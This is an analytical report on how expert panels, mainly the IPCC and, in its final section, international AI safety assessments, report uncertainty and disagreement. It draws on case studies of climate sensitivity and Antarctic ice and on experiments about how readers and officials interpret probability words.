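Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the average global surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and a best estimate of about 3°C. The Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013, lowered the bottom of the likely range to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate because, according to a footnote in its summary, the values from different studies and lines of evidence did not agree.

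Climate models gave an average sensitivity of slightly more than 3°C, while several new studies of the temperature record pointed to about 2°C. These studies compared the warming so far with the extra heat that greenhouse gases had trapped and the share of it that the oceans had absorbed. The assessment gave a range wide enough to include both results, rather than their average of about 2.6°C, which would have matched neither. It also described a sensitivity below 1°C as extremely unlikely and one above 6°C as very unlikely.

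This was a good way to report the disagreement, because governments could see how widely the evidence varied and which extremes they could mostly discount. Anyone who needed a central value had to choose one without the panel's help, but the lack of one accurately reflected the science at the time.

The Sixth Assessment Report, in 2021, restored the best estimate of 3°C and narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C. It did so because scientists now had a good explanation of why the temperature record gave lower values. The models had, if anything, spread further apart, and some of the newest had a sensitivity above 5°C.

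The explanation is that parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed slowly so far, which has helped preserve low clouds that reflect sunlight. As those waters catch up, the clouds should reflect less, and the planet should warm more for the same amount of carbon dioxide. Past warming therefore makes the climate look less sensitive than it will prove to be. Once researchers allowed for this, the temperature record no longer gave much reason to rule out a sensitivity of 3°C or more.

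Satellite observations and detailed simulations had also reduced the uncertainty about how clouds respond to warming, and studies of ice ages and ancient warm periods gave a separate check on climate sensitivity. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from physical processes, the temperature record and ancient climates, and found a two-thirds chance that the sensitivity lay between 2.6 and 3.9°C. The true value could be very low only if all three lines of evidence were wrong in the same direction.

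The experts converged because they resolved a question behind their disagreement, which no method of averaging their 2013 answers could have done. But this took eight years, and they were studying a physical system whose basic rules stayed the same.

Both reports also broke the rule about when to state a likelihood. According to the IPCC's explanation of its guidance, authors should assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. The 2013 report gave only medium confidence to its finding that a sensitivity above 6°C was very unlikely, and the 2021 report gave only medium confidence to the upper end of its very likely range, 5°C. Breaking the rule was probably more useful to readers than following it, since a government would rather have an uncertain estimate of the worst case, clearly labelled, than none.

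### The missing ice

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet holds enough ice to raise global sea level by about five metres. In 2001 the Third Assessment Report described it as stable for the rest of the century and gave an uncertain upper limit for how fast it might disintegrate later. Over the next few years, researchers using satellites and fieldwork saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than they could explain with computer models. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster into the sea.

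When it prepared its 2007 report, the IPCC knew that the available models were unreliable for ice flow, the process that mattered most. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes three options: use the models anyway and add warnings, gather several rougher estimates and publish them all, or calculate what was well understood and call the result a probable lower bound. The IPCC calculated what it understood, added a small amount for ice flow at its recent rate, and left out any future acceleration.

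The result was a projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The report labelled this a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". It added that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 cm higher if ice flow increased in line with global temperature, and that larger increases were possible. The top of the previous report's range had been 88 cm. The new range was narrower and lower, even though scientists had discovered that they understood the ice less well than they had thought.

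In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) blamed the emphasis on consensus. They argued that it fixes policymakers' attention on a number for the expected outcome, at the expense of more extreme possibilities. They made the same criticism of other parts of the report. For example, the estimates of how much extra carbon warming would release came from models that omitted the carbon in frozen ground. They also compared the ice sheets to the ozone layer, where assessments had played down gaps in the models until scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985.

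Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group, and several colleagues called parts of the article misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed out that the summary had stated the limits of its projections in words. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues agreed that the summary included these words but argued that they did not make up for the table, because readers notice numbers and often ignore qualifications. People were already quoting 59 cm as the maximum without any qualification.

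Oppenheimer's group has the stronger argument. A government engineer who needs a height for a sea wall can use 59 cm but not a sentence about limited understanding. Each part of the summary was accurate, but the summary still left many readers with the wrong impression.

Political pressure doesn't seem to explain the decision. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on the assessment's documents and interviews with scientists who had worked on it. The scientists agreed that the old consensus collapsed mainly because of the new observations, and none mentioned being pushed towards a new one. But the IPCC had also changed the writing teams and the chapter structure, which made it harder for the writers to agree on how to present what they didn't know.

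Other teams handled similar problems differently in the same year. The team on climate sensitivity showed the full spread of estimates. The IPCC (2007) working group on effects had medium confidence that warming of 1 to 4°C would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia, raising sea levels by four to six metres or more. A government that read both volumes would have found this long-term figure in one but no West Antarctic projection in the other.

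The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, found no misconduct. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), a commentary that reprints much of the study, she argues that the 2001 authors were overconfident and that their successors failed to explain why they took a different view. She would have published every plausible scenario, including rough calculations, and judged how likely each was where possible. O'Reilly and colleagues also suggest that the IPCC authors could have published the range of numbers and stressed their disagreement, though they accept that not forcing a consensus may have been right.

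### Asking the experts about the ice

Oppenheimer and colleagues had pointed out that the IPCC could have used expert elicitation when its models failed. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall did so in a 2013 study, asking ice-sheet specialists for their own probabilities and weighting the answers with Cooke's classical model. The combined median was 29 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Expanding seawater and melting mountain glaciers could take the total above a metre.

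The specialists disagreed widely, and were both uncertain and divided over whether the recent loss of ice was the start of a long trend or a temporary fluctuation. In 2015 Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal argued that the study had paid too little attention to this. They reanalysed the same answers with a method less sensitive to outlying experts, and got a high-end estimate of 53 cm instead of 84 cm. The difference, which is large for a coastal planner, came entirely from how the analysts combined the judgements.

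Bamber and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 specialists in a 2019 study, this time asking about specific amounts of warming. For 2°C of warming, their median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C, the figures were 51 and 178 cm. With other causes of sea-level rise included, the experts saw at least a 5% chance of more than two metres in the hotter case.

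Elicitation gave governments a probability for the danger that the 2007 table had left out, but it produced no new knowledge about ice. Specialists who rely on the same few observations and models can all be wrong at once.

The Sixth Assessment Report used this kind of evidence without giving it the same standing as the rest. For a future with very high emissions, it projected a likely sea level rise of 63 cm to 1.01 metres by 2100, based on processes in which there was at least medium confidence. Separately, it described a storyline, a physically possible sequence of events with no probability attached. In this storyline, Antarctic ice shelves break up early, the ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland melts faster than expected. The seas could then rise by nearly two metres by 2100 and five metres by 2150.

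The assessment assigned low confidence to those figures, which were based partly on the 2019 elicitation and partly on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. It showed the storyline as a dashed line on the same graph as the main projections. A reader who looked only at the graph would still see it, but would have missed the 2007 warnings, which were given in the text.

Keeping the storyline separate also kept the main projections from depending on a disputed mechanism. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable parts of West Antarctica, and found that its cliffs may not collapse in this way during this century. If the IPCC had averaged the cliff model into the likely range, this result would have cast doubt on the whole range. Instead, it makes one of the ways the storyline could happen less likely and doesn't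 affect the others.

A government can't work out from a storyline how much to spend. Someone siting a nuclear power station might well plan for two metres because failure would be disastrous, while someone building a seaside car park would probably ignore it. For a decision between those extremes, it matters whether the chance is one in ten or one in a thousand, and the authors did not say.

### Whether consensus reports understate danger

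The Antarctic case is the main example in a broader criticism of consensus reports. Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and objectivity, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. When scientists write together, the most dramatic possibilities are the easiest to leave out.

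Most of the evidence comes from comparing forecasts with results. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the seas would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 they rose by 3.3 mm a year. In the summer of 2007, Arctic sea ice shrank to far below what models had predicted. Temperatures rose about as fast as expected.

Fear of embarrassment may add to the effect. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was unusually mild and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of creating panic, and an official promised that it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses about several climate scenarios were worse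 than what the IPCC had published. The climate scientist James Hansen suspected that caution also helped scientists win research money, recalling that those who played down an early warning about West Antarctica seemed to have more success in getting it (Hansen 2007).

These recollections can't show how common the behaviour is. Comparing forecasts with results gives stronger evidence, but it covers only a few quantities, and some of the misses are connected, since faster ice loss also raises the seas. A model that leaves out a process that makes things worse will forecast too low, even if the people using it have no fear of seeming dramatic. Brysse and colleagues accept that several explanations are possible. They also report that the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, predicted more warming and sea-level rise than later occurred.

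The IPCC scientists defended the 2007 report more directly, saying they had made the best judgement they could with what they knew. Most of the rough estimates that critics wanted had not been peer-reviewed, and some came out after the IPCC's deadline. That is a reasonable defence of leaving those estimates out of the main range, but a weaker one of printing a firm upper end that the scientists did not believe they knew.

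A newer study, *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026), suggests the opposite. It used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. The summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the technical summaries, and the press leaned further still. Both stayed within the ranges that the IPCC's scientists had accepted, but mainly emphasised the larger effects within them. Left-wing and right-wing newspapers showed similar patterns.

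Both findings could be true, because they concern different steps. Authors may leave a danger out of the technical report because they can't model it, and the people who summarise that report may then stress the worst of what remains. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. notes in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the study covers only part of a chain that begins with the choice of scenarios. The study can't show whether the technical reports were too cautious, because it uses them as the standard.

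Climate sensitivity doesn't fit the charge very well. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and its 2021 report narrowed that to 2.5 to 4°C. If the 2013 range was wrong at all, it seems to have been too wide at both ends.

The evidence better supports a more limited claim, that group discussion produces ranges that are too narrow. The InterAcademy Council cites studies in which informal procedures, especially those meant to reach consensus, gave less weight to extreme outcomes than formal elicitation did. Whether a narrow range understates the danger depends on what it leaves out. With ice sheets, nearly everything left out would have made the seas rise faster. A similar report on AI could err in either direction, by leaving out a runaway feedback loop or an unforeseen bottleneck.

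### Whether authors use the two scales consistently

The other long-standing complaint is that the choice between confidence and likelihood seems to depend on who is writing. In 2007 the physical scientists had "high confidence" that sea level rise sped up from the nineteenth to the twentieth century. In the same summary, they judged that melting ice sheets had "very likely" contributed to the rise since 1993. Both statements describe past changes in sea level, and a reader can't tell why one uses a confidence level and the other a likelihood. Understanding Uncertainty, a website about risk and statistics, found the choice somewhat arbitrary in places.

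Some of the differences between the working groups were justified. A physicist can often estimate the error in a measurement, while an economist studying the cost of cutting emissions has to predict how people and governments will behave. Of the 26 main conclusions in the 2007 summary on limiting climate change, 22 were qualitative. The InterAcademy Council approved of describing only the evidence and agreement for these. It warned against treating even a range of costs from several models as a probability, because each model rested on different assumptions.

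The new guidance was meant to remove the remaining inconsistency but only partly succeeded. In 2020 Scott Janzwood studied three IPCC special reports and interviewed some of their authors, who were still confused about how the scales related to one another. Authors also increasingly relied on confidence terms. They may have done so out of honesty about how little they could quantify, but it leaves governments with fewer probabilities to use.

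The traceable account, which explains which evidence the authors used and where they disagreed, matters more than the choice of word. With that account, an adviser can correct for an odd choice of scale. Without it, the adviser can't tell whose judgement a label reflects, even if the labels are used consistently.

### Showing each expert's answer

The IPCC's terms describe the view of a group as a whole, so they can't show how its members differ. In 1995, Morgan and Keith, who both prefer not to pool forecasts, interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists individually and asked each for a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity and several other quantities. They then drew the 16 distributions side by side on one chart, identifying each scientist by number instead of name.

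Fifteen of the sixteen distributions overlapped a good deal, and most were centred somewhere between 2 and 4°C. The other expert was nearly certain that doubling carbon dioxide would cause almost no warming. Averaging the sixteen distributions with equal weights would have given negligible warming a chance of about one in sixteen from that expert alone, plus whatever small chance the others gave it. A policymaker who saw only the pooled figure could not have known whether all the experts thought negligible warming was slightly possible or one was nearly certain of it.

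The chart also separated each expert's own uncertainty, shown by a wide bar, from disagreement between experts, shown by bars at different heights. Several scientists gave central estimates similar to their colleagues' but were much less sure of their answers.

The display can still be useful for a yes-or-no question, where each expert's answer is a single point. A panel whose answers were spread evenly from 10 to 80% would have the same average as the split panel, and an IPCC author would probably describe agreement as low in both. A chart with one point for each expert would show that the split panel has two camps with nobody between them, so the minister would know to ask what divides them.

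Displaying every answer lets a legislator pick out whichever expert supports a decision already made, and it gives a single eccentric as much of the chart as a typical expert. The chart, like an average, also depends on whom the organisers invite. Morgan and Keith's one dissenter was 6% of their sample, which doesn't mean that 6% of climate scientists shared the view.

A report can reduce these problems by giving each camp's reasons next to its forecasts and explaining how the organisers chose the experts. It also has to be up to date. The IPCC takes years to produce each assessment, so an omission like the one in 2007 can go uncorrected for a long time. Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed short reports on particular dangers, perhaps from competing teams, with full assessments no more than once a decade. The IPCC does publish special reports, but its main assessments still depend on agreement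 among governments. In October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the next set should appear.

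## Experiments on how readers understand uncertainty and expert conflict

A minister may understand a panel's words differently than the panel intended, even if they were chosen carefully. Psychologists have tested this by giving people forecasts in different wordings, or from experts who agree or disagree, and comparing the participants' answers. Most participants were students or members of the public, but a few experiments used officials.

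### What readers think "likely" means

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each one, they gave the probability they thought the authors intended and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

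Some volunteers had no guidance. Others could click to open the IPCC's table of terms. The rest saw a numerical range beside each term, either the official range or a narrower one within it.

| Term | Official range | Median reading, words only | Median reading, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
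| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the median reader thought "very unlikely" meant 33%, the same as "unlikely" and more than three times the official limit. Overall, 53% of readings fell outside the official ranges. Printing the numbers in the text reduced this to 41%. Access to the table helped less. When volunteers gave a lowest and highest value for the four terms above, both values fell within the official range only 6% of the time without guidance and 13.5% with the table.

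Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained confusing double negatives. The double negatives don't seem to explain the results, because readers gave similar answers to different sentences that used the same term. Readers' age, sex and views on climate change made no consistent difference either.

Reporting the split panel's two forecasts in words alone would make the panel look less divided than it is. A typical reader would take "likely" and "very unlikely" to mean 67% and 33%, which shrinks the gap between the camps from 70 points to 34. If the official ranges were printed beside the words, the reader would take them to mean 70% and 17%, a gap of 53 points.

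Narrower ranges helped readers understand how precise a forecast was. For "very likely", the average gap between a reader's lowest and highest values fell from 23 points with the official range to 11 with a narrower one.

In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a much larger version of the experiment, with almost 11,000 responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. As in the earlier experiment, one group saw the words with the table and another saw numbers in every sentence. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers brought their readings closer to the official ranges in every sample and made those readings more alike across languages. This matters for any international assessment, because translation can add errors. *Lost in translation?*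 found that Chinese readers strayed much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did.

Another solution is to change the official ranges to fit ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new ranges from how Americans said they used the words, and tested them on the answers of Australian and British readers. According to Budescu, only about 40% of readings matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of that gain is automatic, because the new ranges for the extreme terms are wider.

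N. H. Ravindranath, an author of an IPCC summary, saw no reason to change anything. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms at the launch of the latest report, and that none had seriously objected. But people who misread "very unlikely" as 33% don't know they have misread it, so they would have no reason to object.

### When a small chance sounds like a dispute

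The IPCC has separate terms for likelihood and for agreement among experts, but readers confuse the two. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants on how people understand words for small chances. In one, British readers took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "a small possibility" to mean about 15%. But when they imagined a scientist using these words in a round-table discussion, 53% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility".

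Juanchich and colleagues suggest this happens because people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too confident. They also use it for outcomes that the evidence doesn't support at all. When participants saw a graph of projected sea-level rise and had to name an "unlikely" amount, about 60% chose one outside the projected range.

In another of the experiments, 802 people read an IPCC projection about 3°C of warming. They thought more scientists would agree with it when it gave a probability of 10 to 33%, or called the probability small, than when it called such warming unlikely. The wording did not affect how worried they were.

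A panel whose members all gave full automation a 10% chance could therefore sound divided if it called the outcome "very unlikely". Negative words may also affect behaviour. Juanchich and colleagues describe a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate an area if they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than if they read that there was "a small probability" of one. However, in an earlier study, Juanchich (2020) found that people considered negative terms more useful for making decisions, although they trusted positive terms more and put less blame on a forecaster who had used them when a decision turned out to be wrong.

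### Experts who disagree and experts who are vague

If every member of the split panel answered "somewhere between 10 and 80%", the minister would face the same range of probabilities as before, but the experts would no longer disagree. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared situations like these in three studies. People generally preferred two sources that agreed on something vague to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, even when the messages were equally informative. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. But when the possible outcome was bad, preferences split almost evenly, so the result may not apply to warnings of harm.

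Whether people avoid conflicting information also depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants who chose between two gambles, identical except that one came with vague information and the other with conflicting information, overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflicting information. When they compared either gamble with a smaller but certain reward, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from conflict or vagueness. A minister deciding whether to act on a single report faces the second kind of choice, and may treat "one camp says 10% and the other says 80%" as "between 10 and 80%".

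*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar test in which 80 American insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, set premiums for homes that would each cost the insurer $100,000 if a fire, flood or hurricane severely damaged them. Two firms that model such risks supplied the probabilities. In one version, both firms put the annual chance of damage at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm was confident that the chance was 0.5% and the other was confident that it was 2%.

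| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5 to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

These are average premiums for a one-year policy (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers). The insurers charged 25% more when the firms agreed on a range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. The difference between disagreement and an agreed range was small enough to be due to chance. Disagreement seemed to raise the price for floods and hurricanes, though not significantly, and significantly lowered it for fires. In an earlier experiment by Cabantous, French actuaries charged more for disagreement, so the evidence from insurers is mixed.

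Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike uncertain probabilities, but averaging could explain most of the increase in premiums. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged the figures would expect to pay out 25% more than at 1%. The researchers tried to allow for this and still found that insurers added significantly more on top of the expected loss. However, they put that loss at $1,125, when it should be $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). Correcting the figure removes more than a third of the extra charge, but not all of it.

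All 26 insurers who saw the modelling firms agree on a 1% probability of fire considered the firms competent, but only 60% of those who saw them disagree did. For hurricanes, the proportion was about the same whether the firms agreed or disagreed. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and expect specialists to agree about them, but about half the insurers found it odd that two firms would agree on a precise probability for a hurricane. Disagreement may damage experts' credibility mainly where people expect them to agree. If so, a minister who knows how hard it is to forecast AI progress might not think less of a divided panel.

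In an experiment, Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) found that when experts disagreed, people gave extra weight to those who expressed certainty. This rewards experts for overstating their case, so a government has good reason to ask for forecasts it can score later.

### Public support and trust

Disagreement among experts can also make a policy less popular. In 2014 Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen published a survey experiment in which Americans read about an environmental problem and how much scientists agreed about it. Even modest dissent reduced support for a policy to address the problem.

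This may be a response to the information that dissent carries rather than an irrational dislike of it. If some scientists doubt that a problem is serious, the average probability of serious harm is lower, and people may reasonably be less willing to pay to prevent it. In the split panel, adding the 10% camp to the 80% camp creates disagreement and also lowers the average to 45%. An experiment has to keep the average the same to show that disagreement itself has an effect, as Smithson tried to do by using equally informative messages.

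Economists have run similar experiments with inflation forecasts. Pfajfar (2025) describes surveys in the United States and Germany that asked households what inflation they expected, then gave them professional forecasts with randomly varied information about how much the forecasters disagreed. Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025), in *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, report that households responded more to forecasts that seemed precise. The difference was mostly in whether households changed their expectations at all, rather than in how much they changed them. Similarly, some readers of a report on a split panel might ignore the panel completely, rather than all readers giving it a little less weight.

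Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than experts might fear. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on how people react to uncertainty about facts such as the unemployment rate. The experiments had 5,780 participants in total, and one took place on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. This supports stating uncertainty in numbers. But a dispute between experts about what will happen in 2029 is much more unsettling than a margin of error around an official statistic, so the effect on trust could well be larger for AI forecasts.

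### Experiments with officials

Officials can misunderstand vague words at least as badly as students do. Before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote only that it had "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the person who wrote the report later said he expected people to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

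Many intelligence agencies still avoid numbers, partly because they worry that numbers make guesses look scientific. A decision-maker who reads "65%" might then act too readily or see no need for more information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public recruited online. They published their hypotheses before collecting the answers, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result.

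In the experiments, people who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than people who read them as words, and more interested in gathering further information. This is the best evidence against the agencies' fear that numbers push officials into acting rashly.

It is less clear that the same reaction would be good for AI policy. The participants judged proposals like those national security officials face, where caution usually means not going ahead. A minister considering safeguards against fully automated AI research faces the evidence dilemma, so asking for more information is also risky.

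When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025), *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. Experts who write assessments could presumably benefit from similar training, which would take very little time.

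Officials may also pay too little attention to how uncertain a number is. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, including government officials, staff of aid organisations and researchers. Only 162 of the 526 eligible people completed the survey, mostly because interviews could only take place during breaks.

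Participants read about a development programme and said how likely they thought various effects were. They then saw the result of a study, with a randomly chosen estimate and margin of error, and answered again. Vivalt and Coville compared their new answers with those of an ideal reader, who would move towards the study's estimate according to the formula

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's estimate − old estimate)

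Here k is the variance of the reader's old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. Variance measures how uncertain an estimate is, so k is small when the study is imprecise. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by two points, and a study finds a rise of five. If the study is as precise as the official's own estimate, k is 1/2 and the official should now expect 3.5 points. If the study's variance is four times as large, k is 1/5 and the official should expect 2.6.

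Participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise studies, and they changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal reader who started with the same beliefs would expect. They also became too confident, with ranges 31% narrower than the ideal reader's.

The government officials were no more biased than the researchers in responding to new evidence. But they began with higher expectations and more confidence, even though they were less familiar with the programmes. Hiring more technically trained staff might therefore give a ministry better starting beliefs without making it better at allowing for uncertainty.

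Neglecting precision is the more worrying bias for AI, because an official who ignored the wide range around METR's estimate for Anthropic would treat the doubling of progress as much more certain than it is. The bias towards good news is harder to apply, because faster progress may be good news to a ministry that wants economic growth and bad news to one responsible for security. Two departments could therefore read the same forecast and disagree more than before.

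Participants took more account of precision when they saw how many people a study covered than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. They also became more responsive to new information when the usual margin of error was shown together with the range that contained the middle half of the likely values.

### From survey answers to decisions

Most of these experiments recorded what people said straight after reading a few sentences. A minister would have weeks to consider an AI assessment, could ask the people who wrote it what they meant, and would hear from colleagues and lobbyists who want different things. Those conversations might correct a misunderstanding or make it worse. The participants also had little at stake, and the experiments covered topics from floods to inflation, so the size of any effect could be quite different for a government deciding how to regulate AI.

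*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to spend their own money to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they learned them. In one experiment, the researchers told mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, gave them templates, and checked which towns went on to use them. This was a real decision, but it was easy because the letters were cheap, the evidence was consistent, and no rival experts were telling the mayors that the letters wouldn't work.

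It is hard to judge from real security decisions whether better wording would have helped. Friedman points out that people often disagree about whether a policy succeeded, so it is hard to say whether the officials who chose it were too optimistic. Even a clear success can be hard to learn from. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) recounts that President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and that other accounts have him treating it as a coin flip. He seems to have replaced the analysts' different answers with a single figure close to their average. He then ordered the raid, and nobody can know whether he would have if the analysts had all said 50%.

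## How AI assessments report disagreement

Governments can now consult two international assessments of AI. The International AI Safety Report has appeared in three editions since 2024, and a United Nations scientific panel published its first report in July 2026. Both assessments are required to record where experts disagree, but they have mostly described the pace of future capability growth as uncertain, without showing how expert opinion divides.

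### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (the Safety Report) after hosting a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. In it, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but have less control over the Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and the Chair has the final say.

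The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for reporting disagreement. Authors must state clearly where experts agree and "acknowledge where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". If the advisers nominated by governments can't agree on the text, the Chair decides, and any who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The scientists who write the chapters aren't given this option. The rules also forbid policy recommendations. The dispute procedures originally covered only the first report, but the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still described them in July 2025, when the second was being prepared.

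When the first, interim edition came out in May 2024, Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* led with experts' differing views on what AI could already do, how it might develop and how likely extreme harms were. The January 2025 edition followed the same rules, according to the UK government (2025). It reported that experts disagreed about how dangerous it is to release AI models for anyone to download, but broadly agreed that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what already exists.

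For the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote a chapter on what AI might be able to do by 2030. They found "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely" and described four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | The speed of airliners, which levelled off after 1960 |
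| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that take a person a month | The steady growth of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | The fall in the cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but don't give a likelihood or confidence level for any of them. Everyone on the split panel could agree that full automation of AI research by the end of 2029 is plausible, including the half who give it only a 10% chance. Four plausible scenarios might each have a 25% chance, or one might have 85% and the others 5% each, and a ministry would plan differently in those two cases.

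The chapter is better at explaining why experts disagree. Some expect shortages of energy and good data, or shrinking returns from increasingly expensive training, while others expect AI to speed up AI research. But the chapter doesn't report how many experts hold each view. The writing group included Tom Davidson of Forethought, who has modelled how AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who argues that AI is a normal technology. A chart of the contributors' forecasts would have taken little work and been much more informative for governments.

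The chapter gives each group's numbers in one place, where it describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The chapter adds that estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This was presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the specialists' was already higher. From these results, a government can see who disagrees, by how much, and what evidence might narrow the gap.

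In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD paper behind the scenarios, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) gave no probabilities because they considered AI's future too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict it. That is a fair reason not to publish a single set of official probabilities, but it doesn't justify leaving out the experts' individual answers, because someone with low confidence can still give a number and say how easily it might change.

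The OECD paper also offers less independent support for the Safety Report than a reader might assume. Seven of the nine outside experts whom Hobbs and colleagues thank for substantial contributions also chaired or advised on the Safety Report.

The British government's scenarios, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, come with a warning that they are not predictions. The appliedAI Institute, a German research institute, does publish probabilities. Its *Preparing for the age of AI*, from August 2026, gave a 5% chance that AI capabilities would plateau over the next 36 months. Critics can argue with that figure and score it later, but a single institute's estimate doesn't show how experts differ.

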